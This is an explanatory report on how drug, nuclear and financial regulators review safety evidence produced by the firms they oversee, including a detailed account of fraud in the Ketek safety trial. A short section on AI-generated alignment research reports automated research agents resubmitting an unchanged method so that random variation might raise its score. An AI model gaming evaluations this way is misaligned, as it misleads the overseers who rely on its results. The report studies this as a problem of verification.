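# How regulators review safety evidence made by industry: drugs, nuclear power and finance, and what would carry over to AI-generated alignment research

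## Why regulators rely on evidence made by the firms they regulate

In drugs, nuclear power and finance, most of the evidence that a product, a plant or a set of accounts is sound comes from the firm that stands to gain if it is. A drug company tests its own drug on patients. A company that wants to build a reactor calculates how the reactor would behave in an accident. The management of a listed company draws up the accounts that investors use to judge it. An outside body then reviews this evidence. It may ask hard questions and demand more, but it seldom redoes the work from scratch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in *Development & Approval Process*, its public account of how it handles new medicines, that its drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from some limited research on standards.

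Regulators of drugs, nuclear power and finance have decades of experience judging how much they can learn from evidence made by an interested party, including some bad failures. The same problem now matters in artificial intelligence, because developers have begun to use AI systems to study whether AI systems are safe.

### The reviewing bodies

The FDA decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. Its physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review data from the sponsor, the company that runs or pays for the clinical trials. They weigh the drug's benefits against its risks for the patients who would take it. The agency acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the sponsor, and with one another, about what to conclude from the same data.

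The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and oversees their operation. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A company asking the NRC for permission is an applicant, and one that already has it is a licensee. The agency is rewriting its regulations wholesale under a presidential order of May 2025. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules, published on 3 November 2026, that set strict deadlines for hearings in which outsiders contest a licence. The NRC expects to finish the more complex hearings in roughly 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six.

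Japan created its Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012, the year after the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The previous regulator was part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. To restart a reactor, a utility must convince the NRA that the plant meets the safety standards the NRA introduced after the accident, which cover hazards including earthquakes and tsunamis.

In finance, the first reviewer is an outside auditor, a private accounting firm that examines the accounts prepared by a company's management and signs an opinion on them. The company pays for the audit.

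The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that oversees the audits of public companies (PCAOB, 2025). Congress established it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors (SEC, 2026).

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets and receives the accounts of listed companies. It also appoints the PCAOB's members, approves its budget and brings its own enforcement cases. In March 2026 it advertised jobs in a new group that will investigate breaches of auditing standards. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) took this as a possible sign that the SEC is replacing the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors, though the SEC had not said so.

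A firm may not sell a drug or run a reactor until the regulator approves it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the FDA then continues to oversee a drug for as long as it is on the market. The PCAOB inspects audits after they are finished, so investors may already have bought shares based on the accounts by the time its inspectors find a poor audit.

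### Why the firm produces the evidence

The obvious reason is that the evidence is expensive to produce. The FDA generally expects results from two well-designed clinical trials, so that a favourable result in one is unlikely to be due to chance or bias. If the agency ran the trials itself, it would have to find doctors and patients for every candidate drug, including the many that fail, and taxpayers would pay to develop products whose profits went to the firms. Similarly, thousands of companies publish financial accounts every year, and no public body could examine each set starting from the company's ledgers.

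The division of work between public and private bodies varies between industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine oversight regimes, including aviation, the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and company accounts, and recorded who devised the method of checking, who collected the evidence, and who judged it. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the possible harm was severe and hard to predict, where checking was expensive, where the information was sensitive, and where there were only a few firms to watch. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, company staff and public bodies both collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. For annual accounts, private parties handle most of the steps. Nine cases can't establish causes, and the study did not measure whether any of the regimes worked well, so it is better read as a description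 of current practice than as advice.

Regulators also rely on firms' evidence because firms know their own technology better. The engineers who spent years designing a reactor know which of its valves matter most, and a reviewer starts from their documents. A regulator can narrow the gap by hiring specialists, who make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams by Stein and colleagues' count. The gap can also widen when a regulator loses staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026) describes unusually high attrition at the NRC and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows".

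Relying on a firm's knowledge is risky because the people who learn most about a hazard may have the least reason to share it. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the Enron scandal. They propose giving public bodies a legal right to see what the firm and its private auditors know.

The third reason is that placing the burden of proof on companies gives them an incentive to produce evidence. This would hold even if regulators had unlimited money and staff. Whoever bears the burden loses if the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. If the FDA had to prove a drug dangerous in order to keep it off the market, a company would do best by testing as little as possible, since every study could only hurt it. When the company bears the burden instead, a gap in the evidence delays its product. The FDA's *How Drugs are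 Developed and Approved* makes the company responsible for testing the drug and submitting evidence that it is safe and effective. In NRC hearings, the applicant has had the burden of proof unless the presiding officer orders otherwise, under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*. The practice extends well beyond these industries. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies that want to register a pesticide to support the application with studies, either their own or ones they cite.

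A firm can bear the burden of proof without producing all the evidence itself. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse test data and analysis from demonstration projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements, and the agency told worried commenters that the rule doesn't allow it to skip an independent review. FedScoop reports that opponents feared secrecy restrictions on the government data could hinder civilian oversight. Using government data may therefore remove one conflict of interest but still leave outsiders with less to inspect.

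### The conflict of interest

The people who choose what to measure, decide when a study ends and write up the result work for a company that may earn nothing if the regulator says no. *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science*, a law article about environmental and health regulation, calls this research "private science" and describes it as the primary input to regulatory decisions, sometimes the only one. It also cites growing evidence that some private science lacks important scientific safeguards. A financial interest is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. Firms also have their own reasons to be careful, since a drug that injures patients or a reactor that breaks down is expensive for its owner too. But they have less reason to be careful when the harm would come late, fall mostly on other people or be hard to trace back to them.

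Reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. An auditor selected by its client has a reason to be lenient because it hopes to be selected again, which Stein and colleagues list as a characteristic weakness of the arrangement. Who pays matters less than whether the payer can choose someone else. Industry largely funds the PCAOB. The SEC (2026) approved a fee of $306.0 million to support the board in 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, but the fee is compulsory and no company can switch to a more lenient board. Drug companies also pay fees towards the FDA's reviews. Critics regard that as a conflict too, arguing that an agency can come to depend on an industry even when no single firm can dismiss it.

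### Three places where evidence can go wrong

The evidence behind a regulator's decision is produced in several steps. Someone observes an event and makes a source record of it, such as a patient's chart, an instrument log or a bank statement. Someone then selects and analyses the records, and someone draws a conclusion from the analysis. Evidence can become unreliable at each step, and a check that works well at one may be useless at another.

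A safety report can be wrong because its source records are false. A reactor technician who is supposed to test an emergency pump once a month might skip the test and write "pass" in the log. At the end of the year, the plant would report twelve tests and twelve passes, and a reviewer could find nothing wrong by reading the report. To catch this, someone has to compare the technician's log with a record he didn't write, such as the plant's electricity records, to see whether the pump drew power. Regulators use the term data integrity to mean that data are complete, accurate and traceable to source records. They check for it through inspection, which means visiting the firm or using their legal power to demand records. Records can also be false without anyone lying, for example when a gauge reads too low.

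**The record is true but selected or analysed to favour the product.** A company gives a useless drug to patients and measures ten unrelated symptoms. On each symptom, the drug has a one-in-twenty chance of looking effective by luck, so the chance that it looks effective on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one symptom gives a good result, the company reports it and leaves out the other nine. The patients are real and the measurements were recorded honestly, so an inspector who compares the submitted figures with the patients' charts will find that they match. The reviewer needs a list of everything the company measured, and preferably a pre-specified analysis, meaning one whose method the company fixed in writing before anybody knew the results.

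**The analysis is sound but the conclusion does not follow.** Suppose a bank has lost 2% of its loans in each of the past five years. It calculates this correctly, leaves nothing out, and concludes that setting aside 2% will cover next year's losses. But those five years were a boom, and the bank has recently begun lending to much riskier customers. A reviewer who inspected the loan files and recalculated the 2% would miss the mistake, because the figure is correct. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know something about lending and ask whether next year's conditions and customers will be similar enough to those of the past five years for the 2% to hold.

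In practice, one submission can contain more than one of these faults. Distinguishing them is still useful because "the regulator reviewed the evidence" can mean that someone visited the site, reran the numbers, or questioned the reasoning, and few reviews do all three equally well.

### AI-generated alignment research

Alignment research studies whether AI systems behave as intended and how to make them do so. It is AI-generated when AI systems produce most of the experiments, analyses and arguments. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described agents that devised and tested ways of training faults such as deception out of other models. The agents were built on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer could put work like this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed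 by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An outside reviewer would then be in much the same position as the FDA, because the developer would hold the models, the logs and the expertise, and would have a product to release. The evidence could also have similar faults. Chen and colleagues caught some agents resubmitting an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a better score, a form of selection like that in the ten-symptom example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that even correct results could lead to overconfidence about safety if they share the same hidden weaknesses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore calls for independent teams to try to break safety claims before anyone relies on them. That takes people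 and time, and AI systems can produce research faster than people can read it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) notes that one laboratory released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, only some of them with machine-checked proofs. Eigner and colleagues expect AI agents to do most of the checking when output reaches that scale.

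## How the FDA reviews a drug company's clinical-trial data

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA a marketing application containing the results of its clinical trials. FDA reviewers go through the submitted data and rerun the company's analysis. Meanwhile, inspectors visit a few of the hospitals and clinics that treated the patients and compare the submitted figures with the original records. The agency then approves the drug or explains in a letter why it won't.

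### What the company has to prove

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and it must be strong enough that such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. A well-controlled trial allows a fair comparison, usually between patients who get the drug and similar patients who get a placebo or an existing treatment. The company must separately show that the drug is safe.

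The FDA used to require at least two such trials by default. If a drug does nothing, a single trial at the usual statistical threshold has about a 1 in 40 chance of favouring it by luck, and two independent trials have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of both doing so. A second trial also gives some protection against errors not caused by luck, because a dishonest doctor in one trial probably won't be working on the other.

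In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency's new default would be to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Confirmatory evidence can be a second trial, animal studies, results from similar drugs, or data from ordinary medical care. According to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the change is to policy, not law, because Congress has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. The legal experts quoted in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* were less sure that the agency could drop the two-trial standard altogether. One of them, Patricia Zettler, noted that critics already thought the FDA approved drugs on one trial too often.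 Former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The FDA later issued a revised draft guidance, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets as widening the circumstances in which one trial would be enough.

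Relying on a single trial makes it more important to check that trial, because an undetected fault in it can decide whether the drug is approved. Some confirmatory evidence, such as data from ordinary medical care, is also harder to check. *Keeping the End in Mind* (2025), a review of FDA inspections, describes difficulties in accessing the source records behind such data.

### Before the first patient

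*Clinical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FDA oversees trials. A sponsor must notify the FDA before it tests a new drug on people in the United States. Trials run entirely abroad don't require this notice, but they must still meet the FDA's standards of conduct if their results are to support an application. An institutional review board, a committee independent of the sponsor, reviews the trial's ethics and safety.

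The trial's protocol sets out who may take part, what treatment they get, and what the doctors will measure. It should also specify in advance how the data will be analyzed. The Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) records a case from a 1990s workshop in which a company's protocol called for certain analyses, but its submission left out the results. FDA staff ran the missing analysis themselves and got a statistically significant result against the product. The company had no adequate explanation. The staff needed the data to run the analysis, and they might not have known it was missing without the protocol.

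The FDA also advises companies while they design their trials. Some people at the workshop worried that a reviewer who had helped plan a trial would struggle to judge it objectively. FDA reviewers answered that their advice did not commit them to approving anything, and that it would be irresponsible to let a company put patients through a trial the reviewers knew was inadequate. That is a good reason to give the advice, but it doesn't quite answer the worry about objectivity.

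### Rerunning the company's analysis

For an ordinary brand-name drug, the FDA aims to plan its review and choose sites for inspection within 45 days of receiving the application, and to finish the review within ten months of filing it. For drugs with priority status, the corresponding deadlines are 30 days and six months. The agency commits to these deadlines when it negotiates its fees with the industry.

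Jay Siegel, then an FDA official, told the Institute of Medicine workshop how reviewers check a company's data from their desks. They check whether the company followed its protocol, and look for numbers that differ between tables and hospitals whose results look unlike the rest. They review judgement calls, such as the cause of a patient's death, and examine deaths and other serious harms patient by patient. Siegel said that reviewers often spent at least half their time checking whether the data were valid. However, how thoroughly they checked varied with deadlines and workload, and one FDA manager found in an informal survey that the agency's statisticians had no standard procedure for judging data quality.

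Statisticians also run sensitivity analyses, which vary the analysis to see whether the result depends on a questionable part of the data. Suppose that 120 of 200 patients on a drug improve (60%), against 90 of 200 on a placebo (45%). One site treated 20 patients in each group and reported that everyone on the drug improved and nobody on the placebo did. Without that site, the figures are 100 of 180 (56%) and 90 of 180 (50%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Most of the apparent benefit came from that site, so the FDA would want to know what happened there. It can question the sponsor, send an inspector, or both.

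All of this work starts from the numbers the company submitted, so it can easily miss patients whom a doctor has invented. The FDA has to inspect the source records to catch invented patients.

### Choosing which sites to visit

The FDA set up its Bioresearch Monitoring programme in 1977 to protect trial participants and verify the data companies submit, according to FDA's *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), a manual for inspectors. The programme covers the sponsor, any contractor that runs the trial for it, the institutional review boards, laboratories, and the physicians in charge at each site, whom the FDA calls clinical investigators. Inspectors may enter premises and copy records, and the people they inspect must give them access to the electronic systems that hold the data. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) states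 that inspectors may also arrive unannounced.

The FDA is not legally required to use these powers on any particular application. It usually requests site inspections for a drug with a new active ingredient, or for an existing drug with a new dose, use or group of patients. An application can involve hundreds of sites, but according to GAO, reviewers generally pick three to five clinical investigators to inspect.

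Five visits chosen at random would be a poor way to find fraud. Say a trial has 100 sites, three of them fraudulent, and inspectors visit five. The chance that they miss all three is

97/100 × 96/99 × 95/98 × 94/97 × 93/96 ≈ 0.856,

which leaves a chance of about 14% that they visit even one. They would need 21 visits for a better-than-even chance and 63 for a 95% chance. In the late 1990s a domestic inspection took about 70 staff hours, so 63 of them would have taken about 4,400 hours for one trial. And visiting a fraudulent site doesn't guarantee that the inspector will recognise the fraud.

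The FDA uses software that ranks the clinical investigators in an application by 23 risk attributes, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug appeared to work, how many patients died or had severe reactions, and whether anyone has complained. Reviewers use the ranking to choose which investigators to inspect, along with considerations of their own, such as reports that doctors had found out which patients were getting the drug.

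Enrolment matters because a site with more patients has more influence on the trial's result. A doctor who invents 60 patients might change the result, while one who invents four hardly could. Visiting the largest sites also covers more patients. If 1,000 patients are spread over 100 sites, with 60 at each of the five largest, visits to those five would cover 300 patients, while visits to five random sites would cover 50 on average.

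Unusual results also make a fraudulent site easier to find. Suppose the ranking puts two of the three fraudulent sites among the 20 most suspicious. Five random visits within those 20 would have about a 45% chance of reaching at least one of them, three times the chance without the ranking. But the ranking helps only if the fraud leaves a trace in the data. A forger who enrols an average number of patients and gives them average results would be unlikely to stand out.

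Choosing sites by risk also means that inspectors can't use their findings to estimate how common misconduct is across all sites, as an FDA official told the Institute of Medicine workshop. Cochran, the head of the FDA's inspection office for research, says in *Thousands of Sites, Less Than 100 Investigators* that the agency inspects "a representative sample". The sample can't be statistically representative if the agency chooses sites by risk.

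The workshop also heard about a cancer drug for which the FDA had approved a new use before regulators discovered that one of the trial's 157 major sites had falsified data. The drug's benefit held up without that site, but the agency still had to find out whether the other data were sound. Its statisticians calculated that the result would lose statistical significance only if they excluded all 15 of the most influential sites. Inspectors then audited 41 sites, including the four most influential, most of the next 11, and a sample of the smaller ones. The overwhelming majority of the source data matched the application. The audit came ten years after the events and took so much work that the FDA said it could not do the same for every application.

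Some inspections begin with a report from outside the agency. The drug centre received more than 650 such referrals in fiscal 2022 and did more than 90 inspections to investigate possible violations, according to the FDA's *Office of Scientific Investigations Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* (2023). Most referrals are reports that review boards must file by law. Sponsors have been a less dependable source. The Institute of Medicine workshop heard about six doctors guilty of serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. Some sponsors had left the doctors' data out of their analyses, but none had reported the doctors to the FDA.

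### Comparing the figures with the records

At a site, the inspector reads the consent forms, checks that patients qualified for the trial, and compares the submitted data with the patients' records. In that comparison, the inspector concentrates on the measurements used to judge whether the drug worked, on side effects, and on departures from the protocol.

*FDA's Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* (Alfaro, 2024), a training talk by an FDA pharmacologist, describes a late-stage trial in which a doctor had to score each patient from 0 to 6 on ten aspects of their illness. (NDAs and BLAs are the two kinds of marketing application for new medicines.) The protocol required the doctor to examine the patient and enter the scores in an electronic device during the examination, before a three-hour infusion of the trial product. One patient's infusion ran from 9:30 to 12:30,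 but the device recorded that the doctor started entering the scores at 12:45. Another patient's infusion ended at 12:40, and the entry began at 12:52.

The doctor said the examinations had taken place before the infusions, but no document supported this. The device had not broken down, and nobody had made notes on paper. The site said the doctor had entered the scores from memory, which for two patients meant remembering 20 numbers for more than three hours. For some patients, the doctor had also logged in under a colleague's name. This matters because the trial's design barred the examining doctor from seeing other information, such as side effects, that might have revealed who was getting the drug.

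The scores may have looked ordinary, and recalculating them would not have shown when the doctor made them. The discrepancy appeared because the infusion times and the device's clock were separate evidence of what happened that day. The FDA's reviewers recommended a sensitivity analysis to see how much the result depended on the doubtful scores, but did not conclude that the doctor had invented anything.

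### How the FDA grades what inspectors find

The FDA puts each inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the inspector found nothing objectionable, or only minor problems. "Voluntary action indicated" means there were problems but the agency leaves the site to correct them. "Official action indicated" means the problems were serious enough for regulatory action, such as a warning letter or steps to bar a doctor from future trials. Alfaro's example fell into the voluntary class, so that class can include data the FDA has reason to doubt.

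The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 1,076 inspections that received a final classification that year, across drugs, medical devices and other products. Of these, 609 were of clinical investigators.

| Fiscal year | No action | Voluntary action | Official action | Total | Share official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 429 | 110 | 5 | 544 | 0.9% |
| 2021 | 350 | 82 | 5 | 437 | 1.1% |
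| 2022 | 408 | 87 | 9 | 504 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 536 | 136 | 9 | 681 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 484 | 110 | 15 | 609 | 2.5% |

Only 99 of the 1,076 inspections were of sponsors or their contractors, and one of those was classified as "Official Action Indicated". All ten of the programme's warning letters in 2025 went to investigators rather than sponsors, according to *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The summary puts the total for fiscal 2025 at over 1,000 inspections, before the year's count was complete.

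A low share of serious findings could mean that trials are well run or that the FDA grades leniently. The inspector only recommends a class, and reviewers at the agency's drug centre make the final decision. GAO found that between fiscal 2012 and 2020 these reviewers downgraded nearly 60% of the inspections for which the inspector had recommended official action. They upgraded less than 1% of the inspections with a milder recommendation to the official-action class.

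FDA officials gave GAO some reasonable explanations for this. A site may later find documents that it couldn't produce during the visit. The classification also depends on whether someone broke a rule, which can depend on how the protocol is worded. Skipping a test is a violation if the protocol says the doctor must give it at a certain time, but not if it says the doctor may give it. Inspectors therefore have less to enforce when a company writes a vague protocol.

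The inspectors were less satisfied. GAO interviewed 15 of about 100, and six felt the agency was not holding some sites to account. Four said they had five days to write up the most serious cases, compared with the usual 30. The shorter deadline gives inspectors a reason to recommend a milder classification, although 15 hand-picked interviews can't show how often inspectors do this.

The downgrades are less worrying because reviewers can exclude a site's data or demand more information whatever class the site received. An early FDA analysis found that reviewers recommended steps like these for 21% of the brand-name applications with inspections between fiscal 2015 and 2019. The 60% figure therefore reflects how the FDA punishes sites more than how it treats their data.

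The rules are weaker for generic drugs. The maker of a generic normally has to show only that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original. When GAO reported, the regulations for most of these absorption studies did not require anyone to follow a protocol or keep the study records, so inspectors who noticed such failings could not cite them as violations. The FDA had been planning to fix this since 2020 but had postponed its draft rule five times.

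### Too few inspectors

The programme had 108 inspectors in fiscal 2018, 86 in 2022 and 102 in 2023. FDA officials told GAO that they would need about 220 to do all the necessary clinical research inspections. Recruitment had improved by 2023, but more than a fifth of that year's inspectors were new, and it can take up to a year before a new inspector can handle even basic domestic visits alone. Some experienced inspectors had left for better-paid jobs in industry. Between fiscal 2018 and July 2023, about 30% of inspections of clinical investigators needed an extension beyond the date the drug centre had requested.

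GAO recommended that the FDA find out which of its efforts to recruit and keep inspectors were working. In July 2025 the FDA replied that it couldn't give a detailed update because wider policy at the FDA and its parent department was under review. GAO has kept the recommendation open.

The shortage also affects where inspectors go. In the applications for which GAO had data, about two-thirds of clinical investigators worked outside the United States, but most inspections of investigators took place inside it. FDA officials said that domestic visits take less time and that American sites show how a drug performs alongside the care American patients receive. Both reasons are sound, but foreign sites may need more checking. In 1997, the FDA judged that 17% of its foreign inspections called for regulatory action, compared with 4% of domestic ones. Those figures are old, and the agency did not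 choose the sites it inspected at random.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA began to examine some sites remotely, by video or by asking for documents. A December 2022 law lets it require sites to hand over records before an inspection or instead of one. Remote checks save travel, but inspectors told GAO that the wait between a request and the reply gives a site time to alter documents or create new ones. Nine of the 15 inspectors preferred to visit in person, and none preferred remote work. Two thought remote checks could work well for institutional review boards, which have to keep a standard set of documents. The FDA completed 75 remote assessments in fiscal 2024, down from 140 in 2021, and none of the 75 was of a clinical investigator. The agency doesn't treat a remote assessment as equivalent to a visit, though since 2025 it has graded remote assessments in a similar way.

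### The decision

The inspection office summarises its findings for the reviewers assessing the drug. It can also warn them during an inspection if, for example, a site has failed to report serious side effects. The reviewers may then ask it to inspect more sites or the sponsor itself. For some drugs, the FDA also consults an advisory committee.

Bad findings at one site needn't stop an approval. Approval depends on whether the fault is confined to that site and whether the drug still appears to work without the site's data. In 1997 the FDA approved 37 drugs with new active ingredients after inspecting 180 domestic sites, according to the Institute of Medicine. It rated three of the sites "official action indicated", its most serious class. One of the three had enrolled patients who were clearly ineligible, and some of its treatment records were dated before the staff member concerned had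 started working there.

If the evidence is good enough, the FDA approves the drug. Otherwise it sends the company a complete response letter, which refuses approval for now and explains what further information the agency needs. By this stage the trial is usually over, so a site with bad records can't correct how it treated or measured its patients. If the remaining data are too weak to support the drug, the company may have to run another trial.

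## False data in drug trials: the Ketek safety study and FDA enforcement

In April 2004 the FDA approved the antibiotic Ketek (telithromycin). A week earlier, the agency's inspection office had concluded that it couldn't trust the large safety trial the FDA had demanded. The doctor who enrolled the most patients in that trial had already pleaded guilty to fraud. The sponsor, Aventis (later part of Sanofi-Aventis), had received warnings about her before it sent her data to the FDA.

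### Why the FDA wanted another trial

Aventis applied for approval of Ketek in March 2000. David Ross, who was then a safety reviewer for the drug, later told Congress that one patient taking it had developed severe liver damage (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Adequacy of FDA to Assure the Safety of the Nation's Drug Supply*, 2007). The case might have been a coincidence, but Ross feared hundreds or thousands of deaths a year because millions of people would take a common antibiotic. In April 2001, an advisory committee of outside experts asked for a large safety study before approval.

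That study, number 3014, enrolled about 24,000 patients through more than 1,800 doctors within a few months. Aventis ran it in ordinary medical practices, where many doctors were not used to research. Companies usually run trials of this kind after a drug is on sale, and to looser standards, according to testimony in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008). Doctors enrolled patients by calling an automated telephone line, which assigned the patient a drug and notified Aventis's accounts department to pay the doctor $400.

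### The doctor with 407 patients

Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407 patients, about 1% of the town's adults. Another practice in Gadsden enrolled 12. At $400 per patient, she stood to earn about $163,000.

Aventis had hired a contractor, PPD, to monitor the trial. PPD's Ann Marie Cisneros visited Kirkman-Campbell's practice in February 2002 and found something wrong with every consent form she checked. One signature looked forged. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled her entire staff, as well as patients on days when the office was closed. None of her patients had dropped out, and all had supposedly taken every dose. She had reported no side effects in her first 300 patients, although both drugs in the trial were known to cause them. In a safety study, made-up records of patients without side effects make the drug look safer than it is.

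PPD also found that blood results varied too little between patients, which suggested that someone had divided one person's blood among several tubes and labelled them as different patients.

FDA inspectors visited the practice later in 2002. Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearings, called it a routine audit, though Ross testified that the agency already had suspicions. Robert West, an FDA criminal investigator, opened a case that October. He found that sales representatives from drug companies had let Kirkman-Campbell use their names in the trial because they wanted to keep her business. Many of her real patients didn't know they were in a trial. Most of her fraud involved real people with medical files, which made it harder to detect than if she had invented the patients.

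She had also enrolled some of the sales representatives in a migraine study for another company, GlaxoSmithKline. Cisneros understood that auditors for that study had visited the practice and found no problems. West and an FDA inspector reviewed three or four of the study's records and concluded that they were fraudulent. The representatives told them they had never had the symptoms.

Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty in 2003 and received a 57-month prison sentence. The court also ordered her to repay Aventis, treating the company as her victim.

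### What Aventis knew

Aventis's own auditor had visited the site in January 2002, expecting about 100 patients, and found 360. He spent two days on the consent forms, hardly looked at the medical data, and told colleagues the site made him uncomfortable. On 4 March, PPD set out its concerns in a conference call with Aventis.

The company asked a statistician to check the blood results. He lacked the earlier measurements needed for his preferred analysis, so he compared the variation at Kirkman-Campbell's practice with the variation at another site, and found no conclusive sign of fraud. He also examined the telephone log, which showed Kirkman-Campbell enrolling patients every 50 to 70 seconds, and decided that she was very good at using the system. Aventis accepted her explanation that she saw patients first and enrolled them in batches during lunch or on days off, although the protocol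 didn't allow this.

Douglas Loveland, the FDA investigator who later examined the company's conduct, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Aventis had an answer for each allegation but never considered them together. It dealt with the bad paperwork by retraining the doctor and adding explanatory notes to the files, and it stopped discussing the suspected forgery. Loveland said the study director's rule was to submit the data unless Aventis had reasonable proof of fraud. That is a poor rule for a safety study because careless data can be as misleading as invented data. Aventis sent the results to the FDA on 23 July 2002. One of its managers told Loveland that 18 of the trial's doctors had significant compliance problems, including some of those who had enrolled the most patients.

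Other people could have raised the alarm, but under its contract PPD reported to Aventis and had no authority to remove doctors or report them to the FDA. During her visit, Cisneros phoned Copernicus, the review board responsible for protecting the patients. A staff member noted the call but never passed the note on, and Copernicus apologised for this in 2008. Cisneros remembered speaking to Copernicus's president, who denied it.

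Paul Chew, Sanofi-Aventis's head of US research, testified that Aventis had submitted the study in good faith. He said Aventis had made more than 165 phone calls to the practice, and that criminal investigators had powers a sponsor lacked. Those powers made some difference, since West could question the supposed patients, while Aventis by its own account did not talk to them. But Aventis didn't need to prove a crime before asking the FDA for help, and Chew said he wished it had called. The company has since capped enrolment at each site and begun visiting sites soon after they enrol their first patients. Serious breaches of trial standards now trigger an investigation even without signs of fraud.

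### What the advisory committee heard

The FDA took Ketek back to its advisory committee in January 2003, while West's investigation was under way. Aventis had admitted the month before that it knew of problems at the largest site in Study 3014. FDA managers still had the study's results presented without mentioning the suspected fraud, over the objections of the statistician who had reviewed them. The committee voted for approval.

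The agency defended this in *Ketek* (Soreth, Cox and colleagues, 2007), a reply in *The New England Journal of Medicine* signed by five officials. They said the FDA withheld the information to avoid compromising an investigation, according to The Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. Ross pointed out that managers told the committee about the problems in a closed session eight weeks later, while the investigation was still open. The members were also cleared to receive confidential information. Some of them later said that knowing about the problems might have affected what they did.

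If secrecy was necessary, the FDA could have left Study 3014 out of the meeting or postponed the vote. Instead, it presented the results without the warning, and so the experts endorsed a study they could not judge.

### Approval without the safety study

FDA inspectors went on to other sites, and Ross testified that every site they inspected had major problems, a pattern he had never seen before. The agency's investigators recommended criminal referrals for four of the ten sites inspected, according to *Ketek*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In 2003 West proposed a wider investigation covering other sites and Aventis itself. He needed the FDA's drug centre to order the inspections and heard informally that it had declined because of staffing and money.

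In a memo dated 25 March 2004, the FDA's inspection office wrote that the Ketek safety study involved "multiple instances of fraud" and that it couldn't vouch for the data from any site. The FDA approved Ketek a week later for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office quotes the memo in *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*.

The FDA said it had not relied on Study 3014. Applied Clinical Trials' *Research Investigator Conduct Under Scrutiny* reports that the agency relied on the drug's other trials and on safety data from some 3.7 million patients who had taken Ketek abroad. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley* describes this heavy use of foreign data as reportedly unprecedented. Ross objected that the foreign reports were uncontrolled and came from the manufacturer, and said that FDA managers had kept citing Study 3014 as evidence of safety.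 FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee* reports that when a congressman brought up the FDA's website, Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach replied that the website was wrong.

Although millions of patients abroad had taken the drug, doctors report only a fraction of the side effects they see, and nobody had assigned similar patients to another drug for comparison. The FDA had asked for a trial because it wanted better evidence. The trial failed to provide it, but the company still got its approval, so the missing evidence hurt it much less than one would expect for a company that bears the burden of proof.

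### The liver injuries

The FDA received its first report of a fatal liver failure in February 2005, seven months after Ketek went on sale in the United States. In May 2006 its drug-safety office compared the reported rates of acute liver failure for several antibiotics. Ross gave Congress the figures:

| Antibiotic | Reported cases per 10 million uses |
|---|---|
| Levofloxacin | 2.1 |
| Azithromycin | 3.7 |
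| Clarithromycin | 4.2 |
| Moxifloxacin | 6.6 |
| Ketek | 23 |
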